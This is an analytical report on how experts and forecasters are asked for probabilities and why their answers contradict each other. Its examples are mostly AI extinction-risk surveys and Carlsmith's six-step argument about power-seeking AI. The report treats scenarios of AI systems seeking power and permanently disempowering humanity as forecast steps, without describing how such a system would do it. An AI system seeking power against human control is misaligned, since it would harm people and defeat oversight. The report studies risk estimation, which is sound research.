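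GPT-5's rates of conjunction and disjunction errors had a correlation of 0.97 across runs, while the correlation across people was 0.03. Imannezhad and colleagues take the human figure as a sign that several processes produce the errors. It is evidence against noise as the whole explanation, because people with noisier judgement should make more errors of both kinds. However, a habit of giving high probabilities to all compound events could hide that link, since it produces more conjunction errors and fewer disjunction errors. The researchers are also cautious about GPT-5's correlation, which may be an artefact because the model made so few errors. The more useful result for anyone checking forecasts is that GPT-5 made almost no errors on complements but still got nearly one conjunction in five wrong.

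## Ways of asking experts for the numbers

A survey's design determines which inconsistencies can appear in an expert's answers. If the form asks only for the chance of catastrophe and calculates the chance of survival by subtraction, the two always sum to 100%. If it asks for them on separate pages, they may not, and the analyst can see that the expert's estimates are inconsistent. If the form never mentions survival, the expert's view of it may conflict with their answer on catastrophe without the analyst finding out.

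### From the event to the form

Anyone asking experts for a probability must first define the event. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues counted AI as causing human extinction if the population fell below 5,000 before 2100 and AI was a proximate cause. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks more loosely about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods that nobody knows how much of the researchers' probability falls on literal extinction. A researcher who answers 10% to the AI Impacts question and a superforecaster who answers 0.4% to the narrower one may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

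The deadline needs the same care. If a pandemic begins in December 2049 and most of its victims die in 2050, a question about "a pandemic by 2050" has no clear answer, and an expert may count the pandemic in one question and leave it out of another.

The designer then chooses which probabilities to ask for. Asking for the probabilities of both the whole scenario and its steps, as Good Judgment did, exposes any gap between the whole and the product of the steps. The designer has to state on the form that each step assumes the earlier ones, or multiplying the answers may be a mistake. A simpler check is to ask about a broad event and a narrower one inside it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies long-range forecasting, does this with its expert panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes asking about a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10% of humanity,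 and about one on that scale directly caused by AI.

*Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) reports earlier findings that people's probabilities for an event and its complement sum to 100% less often when unrelated questions come between the two. Asking the two questions together prevents contradictions, while asking them apart shows how firmly the expert holds either number. An expert who says 50% to both also gives answers that sum to 100%, but may only mean "I don't know".

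With a partition, the form can reject answers that do not sum to 100%. This is convenient, but it loses the evidence that the original answers were incoherent. The Americans whose totals for pairs of states were so far off 100% would have had to lower their numbers to fit, and only the lowered numbers would have been recorded. Forcing the total to 100% also does not reduce partition dependence. For a quantity such as the number of deaths, the designer can avoid choosing ranges by asking directly for quantiles, such as the death toll that the expert thinks has a 10% chance of being exceeded. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, contrast this with the usual format, which asks for a probability for each range.

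The most thorough method is to have the expert fill in a joint table, which gives a probability for every combination of events. For two events it has four cells (both, only the first, only the second, neither), and if the cells sum to 100%, every probability that the analyst derives from them is coherent. But each further event doubles the number of cells, so six events need 64. Carlsmith's six steps need only seven cells, because each step counts only if the earlier ones have happened. The expert therefore only has to give a probability for each number of steps completed, from zero to six.

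Written reasons help an analyst tell a real contradiction from a misunderstanding, such as the one that may lie behind the superforecaster's 15%.

### Overlapping questions to AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of the 19,874 invitations sent to authors who had published at six leading venues received a response, and the analysis covers 1,580 people.

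Each respondent gets one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The general question is how probable it is that "future AI advances" will cause it. The second is how probable it is that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause it, and the third is the general question with "within the next 100 years" added. Both of the narrower events imply the general one, so neither can be more probable than it. Yet in 2023 the median was 5% for the general question, 10% for the one about control and 5% for the one with a deadline. As in Istanbul, naming a cause seems to have raised the estimate. The evidence is weaker here, because answers cluster on round numbers and a median can double if a few people answer 10% instead of 5%.

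In the latest round the general question got a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Portfolio gives the mean for all three versions together as 18.2%, so the two narrower questions must also have averaged about 18%. Grace regards this agreement as a sign that the result is robust. If one random group puts the risk within a century at 5% or more, the risk over all time should be at least that high. This is a fair argument for a lower bound. But respondents may also be reacting to the words "AI" and "extinction" and paying little attention to the rest of the question. Researchers who expect nearly all the risk to come from losing control this century would give the same answers, and a survey that shows each person one version cannot distinguish them from inattentive respondents.

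Answers to the surveys' questions about automation conflict much more. The surveys ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance to all tasks by 2047 but to all occupations only by 2116. In the latest round the dates were 2042 and 2098, so the gap has shrunk from 69 years to 56.

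Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that they expect to be among the last to be automated. Some people may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions say to ignore adoption. Thinking about the hardest jobs could by itself lead people to give a later date, but the survey changed all these things at once, so it cannot isolate that effect.

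The form of the answer also changed the forecast date. Half of the 2023 respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of automating every task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The chance reached 50% in 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second. Grace and colleagues combine the two with equal weight, which gives a single date of 2047 that matches neither group's answer.

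### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimate the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other causes. They wrote out their reasons and argued in teams, and they could revise their numbers and win prizes for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

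According to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The superforecasters' medians by cause are below. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
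| Pathogens | 1.8% | 0.01% (engineered only) |
| Sum of the above | 7.9% | 0.46% |
| Any cause (asked directly) | 9% | 1% |

Each total may exceed the sum of the listed causes without breaking any rule, because the list is incomplete. But it is odd that unlisted causes account for about an eighth of the risk of catastrophe and more than half of the risk of extinction, since it is hard to think of one more likely than AI to kill everyone. If extinction by an AI-designed pathogen counts under both AI and pathogens, the true remainder is even larger. The median expert gave 3% to AI and 0.55% to nuclear war, which leaves about 2.5 points of the 6% total for pathogens and everything else.

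Taking medians can also create a gap between the total and the sum of its causes, even when each forecaster's own answers add up. Suppose three forecasters each put the total at 1%, and each assigns all of it to a different cause. The median total is 1%, but the median for every cause is zero. Checking whether anyone contradicted themselves therefore requires the individual answers. At least some people apparently did, since one participant recalled seeing teammates give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050.

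Another pair of answers looks harder to reconcile. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI when told to assume that artificial general intelligence, or similarly transformative AI, would arrive by 2070. By the law of total probability, a forecaster can do this coherently only if they give such an arrival less than a 25% chance. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report that same year gave a median of 40% for artificial general intelligence by 2070. They were a separate panel and these are again medians, so this is a reason to look at the individual forecasts rather than proof of a contradiction.

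### One in 20 or one in 15 million

FRI also surveyed the public. When asked for percentages, 912 college graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

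The first figure fell by a factor of 750,000. The follow-up switched from percentages to odds and added examples at the same time, so either change could have contributed, though many readers credit the switch to odds. The median was close to the rarest of the three examples quoted above. The follow-up was also a later survey of people who had already encountered the subject. To separate the causes, researchers would have to randomly assign people to percentages or odds, with or without examples, and vary how rare the examples are.

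AI accounts for 40% of the extinction risk in the percentage answers and 50% in the others. Both shares are possible, so a coherence check would not have detected the problem.

Grace doubts that the effect undermines the AI Impacts results. She argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also answered 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a tiny number rounded up, and those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. These are good arguments against the idea that people round up, but weaker ones against the possibility that many respondents have no number in mind and pick one that feels small on whatever scale they see. AI researchers who have thought hard about the question are probably less prone to this than the public, but nobody seems to have run the follow-up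 on them.

Asking for whole percentages can make even experts with firm views seem to contradict themselves. Someone who puts three separate risks at 0.4% each has to enter 0% for each and 1% for the total, and the mismatch is only due to rounding. A better form accepts decimals and immediately shows the answer as a frequency too, so a person who types 0.5% also sees "1 in 200".

### Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's classical model

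Structured protocols set rules for how experts share information and how an analyst combines their answers into one result. They were designed mainly to limit group pressure and overconfidence, and they mostly leave coherence across linked events to whoever writes the questions.

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran one in late 2025 with 272 experts. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes three rounds covering 24 categories of AI risk. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives the five highest figures as 21.5% for dangerous capabilities,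 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for concentration of power, 16.6% for an AI arms race and 12.8% for false information.

These add up to 89.9%, but the categories overlap, since an AI with dangerous capabilities might do its damage through a cyberattack. The chance of at least one of the five could be anywhere from 21.5% to 89.9%. The researchers warn against combining the figures, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). One extra question about the chance of a catastrophe from any of the five causes would have narrowed this range, but further rounds would not have.

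In the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), each expert privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible probability and a best guess. The experts then see each other's anonymised answers and discuss them with a facilitator. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these. The discussion can reveal that two experts have read a question differently, but no step compares the answers to different questions.

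In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts work towards an agreed answer. They first judge an uncertain quantity alone, usually by giving a median and quartiles, and a facilitator fits a probability distribution to each person's answers. The group then agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. The agreed distribution guarantees coherence for a single quantity. SHELF has additional methods for linked quantities, such as eliciting one quantity first and then the other for several assumed values of the first, but the facilitator has to choose to use them.

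Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on "seed" questions, whose answers only the analyst knows. Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for these questions and for the questions of interest. They get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true answers about as often as the percentiles imply, and those who score below a cutoff get none. The score rewards accuracy on the seed questions, so an expert can get a high weight and still give conflicting probabilities for a catastrophe and its steps.

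### Conditional trees

A conditional tree links a distant catastrophe to events that people can observe sooner. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 and which earlier events would change that number most. An event qualified if the interviewee thought it at least 10% likely, sometimes assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it did not.

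These events are indicators, not steps. Extinction remains possible if an indicator never occurs, so multiplying along the branches does not give the whole risk. The law of total probability again constrains the answers. A forecaster who gives extinction 2%, an indicator 25%, and extinction 5% if the indicator occurs has to give extinction 1% if it does not. People may well forget this adjustment, because the absence of a disaster does not feel like new information. Leaving the figure at 2% would imply an overall risk of 2.75%.

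The researchers ranked the questions by how much a forecaster could expect to learn from the answer, which depends on how far the forecast would change and how likely that change is. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths with an ineffectual response. The ranking relies on eight people's quick judgements of small conditional probabilities, so any incoherence in those judgements directly affects it. For example, the forecaster who left the figure at 2% would seem to learn from the indicator only when it occurs.

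### Training the experts

Designers can also teach experts the rules of probability before asking for their estimates. Mandel tested this on 43 trainees at the Canadian Forces School of Military Intelligence. They solved eight problems, took a short tutorial and solved eight more of matched difficulty. In each problem, a stranger belonged to one of two equally large groups, A or B. The trainees learned how common some attribute was in each group and whether the stranger had it, then gave the probability that the stranger belonged to each group.

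In one problem, trainees had to give the probability that a stranger belonged to each of two groups, given that the stranger had an attribute shared by 42% of Group A and 2% of Group B. The tutorial taught them to picture such problems as counts of people. If 100 people are split evenly between the groups, 21 people in Group A and one in Group B have the attribute, so the chance that the stranger is in Group A is 21 out of 22, or about 95%. A common mistake is to answer 42% and 2%, which sum to only 44%. The tutorial also told trainees that the probabilities for the two groups should sum to 100%.

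The average sum rose from 0.91 before the tutorial to 0.99 after it. The share of people whose answers summed correctly on all eight problems rose from 54% to 83%, excluding three people who had mostly answered 50% to both. Answers also moved closer to the correct ones, especially for the likelier group, where the errors had been larger.

Part of this gain in accuracy follows from the gain in coherence. The correct answers sum to 1, so if a trainee's answers sum to 0.91, they are too low by 4.5 points on average, and correcting the sum removes that average error. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so practice may have helped. The second test also came straight after the tutorial, with the two probabilities side by side. The problems supplied every number needed. A forecaster judging the risk of a pandemic must estimate figures like the 42% and the 2% unaided, and a tutorial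 on trees of counts does not help with that.

### Questions for one pandemic scenario

The set below is for a pandemic that people cause by accident or on purpose. Every expert should first read these definitions:

- A *human-caused outbreak* infects at least 100 people, has its first human case between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, and results from a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. A panel named in advance decides the origin on the balance of evidence.
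- A *human-caused pandemic* is a human-caused outbreak that the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency and that kills at least 10 million people, both within three years of the first case. The WHO's central estimate of deaths decides.

The last two columns show an invented expert's answers and the chance of a human-caused pandemic that each implies.

| Type | Question | Answer | Implied chance |
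|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | How likely is a human-caused pandemic? | 2% | 2% |
| Steps | How likely is at least one human-caused outbreak? If there is one, how likely is the WHO to declare an emergency over at least one within three years? If it does, how likely is at least one of those to kill 10 million people within three years? | 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.6% |
| Complement | How likely is it that there will be no human-caused pandemic? | 99% | 1% |
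| Partition | How far will things go: no human-caused outbreak, an outbreak but no emergency, an emergency but no pandemic, or a pandemic? | 70%, 24%, 5%, 1% | 1% |
| Broader event | How likely is a pandemic of any origin that otherwise meets the same definition? | 1.5% | At most 1.5% |
| Indicator | How likely are the US, the EU and China all to require DNA-synthesis companies by law to screen orders by the end of 2029? How likely is a human-caused pandemic if they do, and if they do not? | 30%, 1%, 2% | 1.7% |

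The form should accept decimals, show each answer both as a percentage and as 1 in X, and ask for a sentence or two of reasons after the first question. Unrelated questions should separate the questions about the whole scenario, its complement and the partition, and experts should not see their earlier answers. Half the panel should estimate the steps before the whole scenario, since working through the steps may change the direct estimate. Only the answers for the partition need to be forced to add up to a set total, and the analyst should save each expert's original numbers before adjusting them.

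One of the unrelated questions can test accuracy, because it will have an answer within a few years. The tournament asked how many international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths the WHO would declare by 2030. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups predicted about two.

This expert's answers conflict in several places, and the partition helps to locate one of the causes. It implies a 30% chance of an outbreak and a 20% chance that an outbreak leads to an emergency, the same as in the steps. But it implies a 1 in 6 chance, or about 17%, that an emergency becomes a pandemic, where the expert had said 10%. The analyst now knows to ask about the death toll and doesn't need to ask about the laboratories or the WHO.

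## Multiplying the steps of a catastrophe

When an expert's estimate for a whole scenario disagrees with the product of the probabilities they gave its steps, one reason to trust the product is that anyone can check how the expert arrived at it. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI is a good case for judging how far to trust the product, because he and 21 superforecasters all estimated probabilities for the same six steps.

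Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put his own probability on each step. Multiplying his figures gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. The table sets his figures beside the median answers that superforecasters gave in two later rounds.

| Step, by 2070 and given all earlier steps | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
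|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, advanced AI systems that plan strategically | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
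| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of the figures above** | 5.1% | 0.89% | 0.21% |
| **Median answer for the whole scenario** | – | 0.3% | 1% |

Carlsmith treated his numbers as rough. When he entered high-end estimates for every step, the product rose to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%. He did not say in his note on the change which steps he had revised, but small changes would be enough. Raising both 65% figures to 75%, both 40% figures to 46%, and the 80% figure to 92% doubles the product.

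### What the superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment to run the review. Ten of the 21 superforecasters counted as AI experts. The forecasters first answered alone, in September 2022, and Carlsmith published their numbers in a spreadsheet under labels such as "AI Expert #9".

For 13 of the 21 forecasters, the probability given for the whole scenario equals the product of the steps, apart from rounding. Most of them probably achieved this coherence by just multiplying. AI Expert #8 gave the whole scenario 0.000002%, and the steps multiply to 0.00000175%. Nobody has intuitions fine enough to match the product that closely. The survey also included the concern that multiplying many steps gives too low a number, and a question about whether the product differed from the estimate people would have given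 directly, which encourages them to work out the product. These forecasters' figures for the whole scenario are probably not separate estimates, so the match is no evidence that the steps were right.

Three more forecasters gave answers too vague or incomplete to compare. One skipped a step, one put the whole scenario at "less than 1%", and one answered "20% or around 0%". That leaves five forecasters whose two figures differ by more than rounding would explain.

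| Forecaster | Product of the steps | Answer for the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|
| AI Expert #4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI Expert #9 | 0.41% | 15% |
| AI Expert #10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert #1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert #6 | 16% | 12% |

AI Expert #4's answers are 700 times apart, and a misreading of the questions could explain nearly all of the gap. This forecaster gave the last three steps 7%, 5% and 6%. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, these are very low, and together they shrink the total by a factor of almost 5,000. But if AI Expert #4 was giving the overall chance of events getting that far, the three figures fit well with the forecaster's 5% for the whole scenario, apart from the small rise at the end. This is a guess, and the forecaster declined to publish the review that might have confirmed it.

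AI Expert #10's gap may come from averaging. This forecaster answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged each pair of answers. The product of the averages generally differs from the average of the products, so both original sets of answers could have been coherent.

AI Expert #9 is the superforecaster whose 15% and 0.41% began this report. If the 15% covers every route to an AI catastrophe, then routes outside the six steps must account for 97% of the risk. That is possible, but it would mean that this forecaster thought Carlsmith's argument had missed nearly everything that matters. Before changing the numbers, anyone repairing these answers has to establish whether the forecaster believed that.

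Despite their faults, the steps help locate disagreement. By the final round, the superforecasters' medians for the first three steps multiplied to twice Carlsmith's figure, but their medians for the last three multiplied to a fiftieth of his. So the two sides disagreed because the superforecasters expected people to notice and contain the damage, not because they doubted that powerful AI was coming or that it would be hard to align.

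The forecasters also disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe. In the first round, nine superforecasters gave the sixth step 95% or more, while AI Expert #1 gave it 0.1%. Carlsmith regards this step as largely a matter of ethics, since it depends on how bad a future run by such systems would be. Readers who only want to know whether humanity will lose control can stop at the fifth step, where the product is 5.4% using Carlsmith's estimates and 0.5% using the superforecasters' final medians.

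### Why the medians do not multiply

In September 2022, the superforecasters' median probabilities for the steps multiplied to 0.89%, three times their median for the whole scenario. In May 2023, after they had discussed the questions as a team and others had joined, the medians for the steps multiplied to 0.21%, a fifth of the median for the whole scenario. A group of perfectly coherent people can produce either pattern, so neither result proves that the forecasters were incoherent.

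Suppose three forecasters each judge a scenario with two steps. The first gives the steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the second 0.1 and 0.9, and the third 0.5 and 0.5. If each reports the product as the probability of the whole scenario, their answers are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.25, and the median is 0.09. But the median for each step is 0.5, and multiplying those medians gives 0.25. The results differ even though each forecaster's answers are consistent, because the step medians match the third forecaster's judgments, while the other two each think one of the steps is unlikely.

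A scenario with three steps can produce the opposite gap. If three forecasters each give 0.9 to a different step and 0.1 to the other two, each puts the whole scenario at 0.009. But the median for each step is 0.1, so the product of the medians is 0.001.

The September answers resemble the first example. Many superforecasters thought one step very unlikely, but they chose different steps. AI Expert #8 gave 100% to the second and third steps and 0.001% to the fourth. AI Expert #2 gave the fifth step 0%. Non-expert #3 put the third at 5% and the fifth at 1%. Most of these very low answers have little effect on the median at each step, but a single one can make a forecaster's own product very small. For the twenty people who gave a usable number for every step, multiplying each person's steps and then taking the median yields 0.14%. Multiplying the medians in the table yields 0.89%. The sixfold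 difference comes entirely from the order of the arithmetic, since both figures use the same people's answers.

The spreadsheet gives only medians for May 2023, so, as with the tournament, we can't tell whether any individual forecaster was incoherent. The direct answer in that round may have been higher because forecasters remembered routes outside the six steps, because their answers were arranged as in the second example, or because some forecasters contradicted themselves.

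In the same round, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. Assuming it arrived by then, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would destroy humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200. These two medians multiply to 2.4%, more than ten times the product of the six. The later deadline and looser definition explain some of the difference. The rest may be due to the number of steps, which critics of this method consider its main weakness.

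### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which implies at most a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

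Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this case to explain an error named by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a reasonable-sounding probability, multiplies them, and gets a tiny number. Yudkowsky thinks the method is hopeless because people don't adjust enough for the earlier stages having happened, avoid probabilities near 100%, and forget that the outcome might happen in other ways. A sceptic who wants a low number can also keep adding stages to lower it.

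One failed forecast cannot prove all this. Arbital allows that a low estimate in August 2015 may have been reasonable, and criticises only the 50% for the later stages. Even there, the comparison with the markets in March is a little unfair to Silver, because traders by then knew how Trump had passed the first four stages and who was left in the race. Silver's 50% had to cover every way of getting that far, including narrow escapes. Still, a candidate who has survived four rounds, each with a supposed 50% chance of elimination, is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so 50% for each remaining round seems too low.

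**Conditioning.** Multiplying the probabilities of steps without conditioning each on the earlier ones can greatly understate the risk, as a made-up example shows. A forecaster thinks that AI companies are either all careful or all careless, with a 50% chance of each. A disaster happens only if four safeguards all fail. Each fails with probability 10% if the companies are careful and 90% if they are careless, independently of the others. At the outset, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying four of these gives 6%. But if the first safeguard fails, the companies are probably careless, so the chance that the second also fails is 82%. The chances for the third and fourth, given that all the earlier ones failed, are 89% and 90%. Multiplying 50% by these three figures gives the correct answer, 33%. A forecaster who understands the need to adjust but moves only halfway from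 50% to each of these figures gets 16%.

Yudkowsky's examples of the fallacy included Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in a post, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, he did not think it likely that running a revived mind on a computer would be too expensive, because a world where the earlier steps had succeeded would have very cheap computers. Carlsmith reasoned similarly about his fourth step. He thought serious damage was much more likely if the incentives were strong and safe systems were much harder to build, because people would then probably be building dangerous systems that they were tempted to deploy.

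Neither reply shows that the adjustment was large enough, and Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine being so surprised. The Good Judgment data cannot settle the question either, because nobody asked the superforecasters for the unconditional probability of each step to compare with their conditional answers.

More recently, the philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, disagreed about the same question. Bentham's Bulldog split the case for AI catastrophe into five stages with probabilities of 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 2.6%. He knew about the supposed fallacy and answered that he was explicitly conditioning each stage on the earlier ones. Harms objected that saying so does not make the adjustment big enough. Bentham's Bulldog had appealed to general uncertainty about each step, but Harms thinks such caution does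 not belong in a chain of specific imagined worlds. Harms gives the example of a forecaster estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. If 99% feels reasonable for each year, the estimates imply a 63% chance that everyone dies.

The example supports Harms's point about caution, but it also shows that the error can go in either direction. Here, splitting survival into steps that all had to go right made catastrophe look likely. Calculating from survival stories can therefore mislead in the opposite direction from Carlsmith's method.

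Pulling probabilities towards the middle lowers the estimate for a scenario when most of its steps are nearly certain, but can raise it when one step is unlikely. If an event with a 90% chance is split into ten steps, the steps must average about 99%, so a forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step will give the event at most 35%. The same bias also raises low probabilities. Under the noise model of Costello and Watts, with a 5% chance of misreading each remembered case, steps of 90%, 90%, 90% and 5% become 86%, 86%, 86% and 9.5%, which raises the product from 3.6% to 6.0%.

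The superforecasters often gave extreme probabilities. Of their 125 answers about individual steps, 28 were 90% or higher and another 28 were 10% or lower. Ordinary survey respondents might give fewer extreme answers.

Carlsmith tried to test whether his result depended on the number of steps. He reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is weak evidence, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. The unrounded product is 4.6%, which is slightly too low. Anything that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the shorter version should give at least the 5.1% that the six give. The gap is well within the noise he acknowledges, but it suggests that he was aiming for consistency and had not derived the second answer independently.

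The critics are right that multiplying the steps can give too low a probability, because the catastrophe may not need every step. Carlsmith says his 5% is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two for other routes. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or less advanced systems might seek power. Kaufman considered other ways cryonics could work and thought them too unlikely to matter.

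An estimate that leaves out some routes to catastrophe is wrong only if someone uses it as the total risk. Bentham's Bulldog did not use his 2.6% this way. As Harms notes, he gave a separate 8% to catastrophes in which people misuse an AI that obeys them. By his figures, the route he left out of the calculation was about three times as likely as the one he included, so quoting 2.6% as his estimate of the danger from AI would badly misreport him.

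None of these objections refutes the chain rule. It is a theorem, so if the step probabilities are right, the product is too. Estimating the whole directly has its own problem, as the Istanbul forecasters showed. Carlsmith notes that a bias in one method does not show that another is better, and that condensing an argument into a few premises can hide how many things have to go right. Four of the five forecasters in the table gave a direct answer higher than the product of their steps, but theory alone cannot determine which method was at fault.

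Kaufman proposed looking at track records. He pointed out that businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who pass each stage, and that this does much better than guessing the overall rate. This is a fair example of the method working, but a business can measure each stage on its own customers, while nobody can count how often a trillion-dollar AI accident leads to human disempowerment.

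### Does splitting a forecast make it more accurate?

In the most relevant experiment, reported in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988), 36 people forecast real events, both singly and in combination. The researchers also calculated the probability of each combination from the separate and conditional probabilities that people gave. These recomposed estimates were no better calibrated than the direct ones, meaning that events given, say, 30% did not happen any closer to 30% of the time. They were also no better at separating the events that happened from those that did not. Coherence was not closely related to accuracy. Multiplying did not greatly improve or worsen these forecasts, which is a difficulty for both sides of the dispute over the fallacy. But the forecasters were untrained,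 and with so few of them the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Splitting a quantity into parts can help a lot when people have no feel for the size of the answer. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested this with 280 people and ten quantities that the researchers could look up. Some people estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated parts that multiply to give it. The table shows the factor by which the typical estimate was wrong for some of these quantities, where 1 is a perfect estimate.

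| Quantity | Direct estimate | Multiplied parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year (24 million) | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels (4.2 billion) | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* (17 million) | 7.8 | 11 |
| US presidents (41 at the time) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| US bank failures in a year (4,004) | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year (2,800) | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. It went wrong in the question about immigrants, where people disagreed as much about each part as about the total, so the parts were no easier to estimate, and their errors tended to be in the same direction. MacGregor and Armstrong note that if two parts are each 20% too high, the product is 44% too high. Carlsmith's argument has six parts, and if each were 20%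 too high, the product would be about three times the true value.

A tiny probability is also an extreme number, and people's answers about extinction ranged from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million depending on how the survey asked. This is a reason to expect steps to help, since they are often familiar-looking probabilities between 5% and 95%, which people handle better than probabilities of around one in a million. But the experiment tested factual quantities, and its parts included numbers that many people roughly knew, such as the population of the United States. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, advises splitting a problem only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole.

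Carlsmith's steps meet that condition only in part. In the first round, the middle half of the superforecasters' answers ran from 70% to 95% for the incentives to build advanced systems, but from about 1% to about 30% for whether a disaster would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. Splitting the scenario left most of the difficulty in this fifth step and did not reduce it much. MacGregor's review also recommends splitting the same problem in several ways and comparing the results, which would help here if different people drew up the lists. Carlsmith's three-premise version was a start, but he wrote both lists himself.

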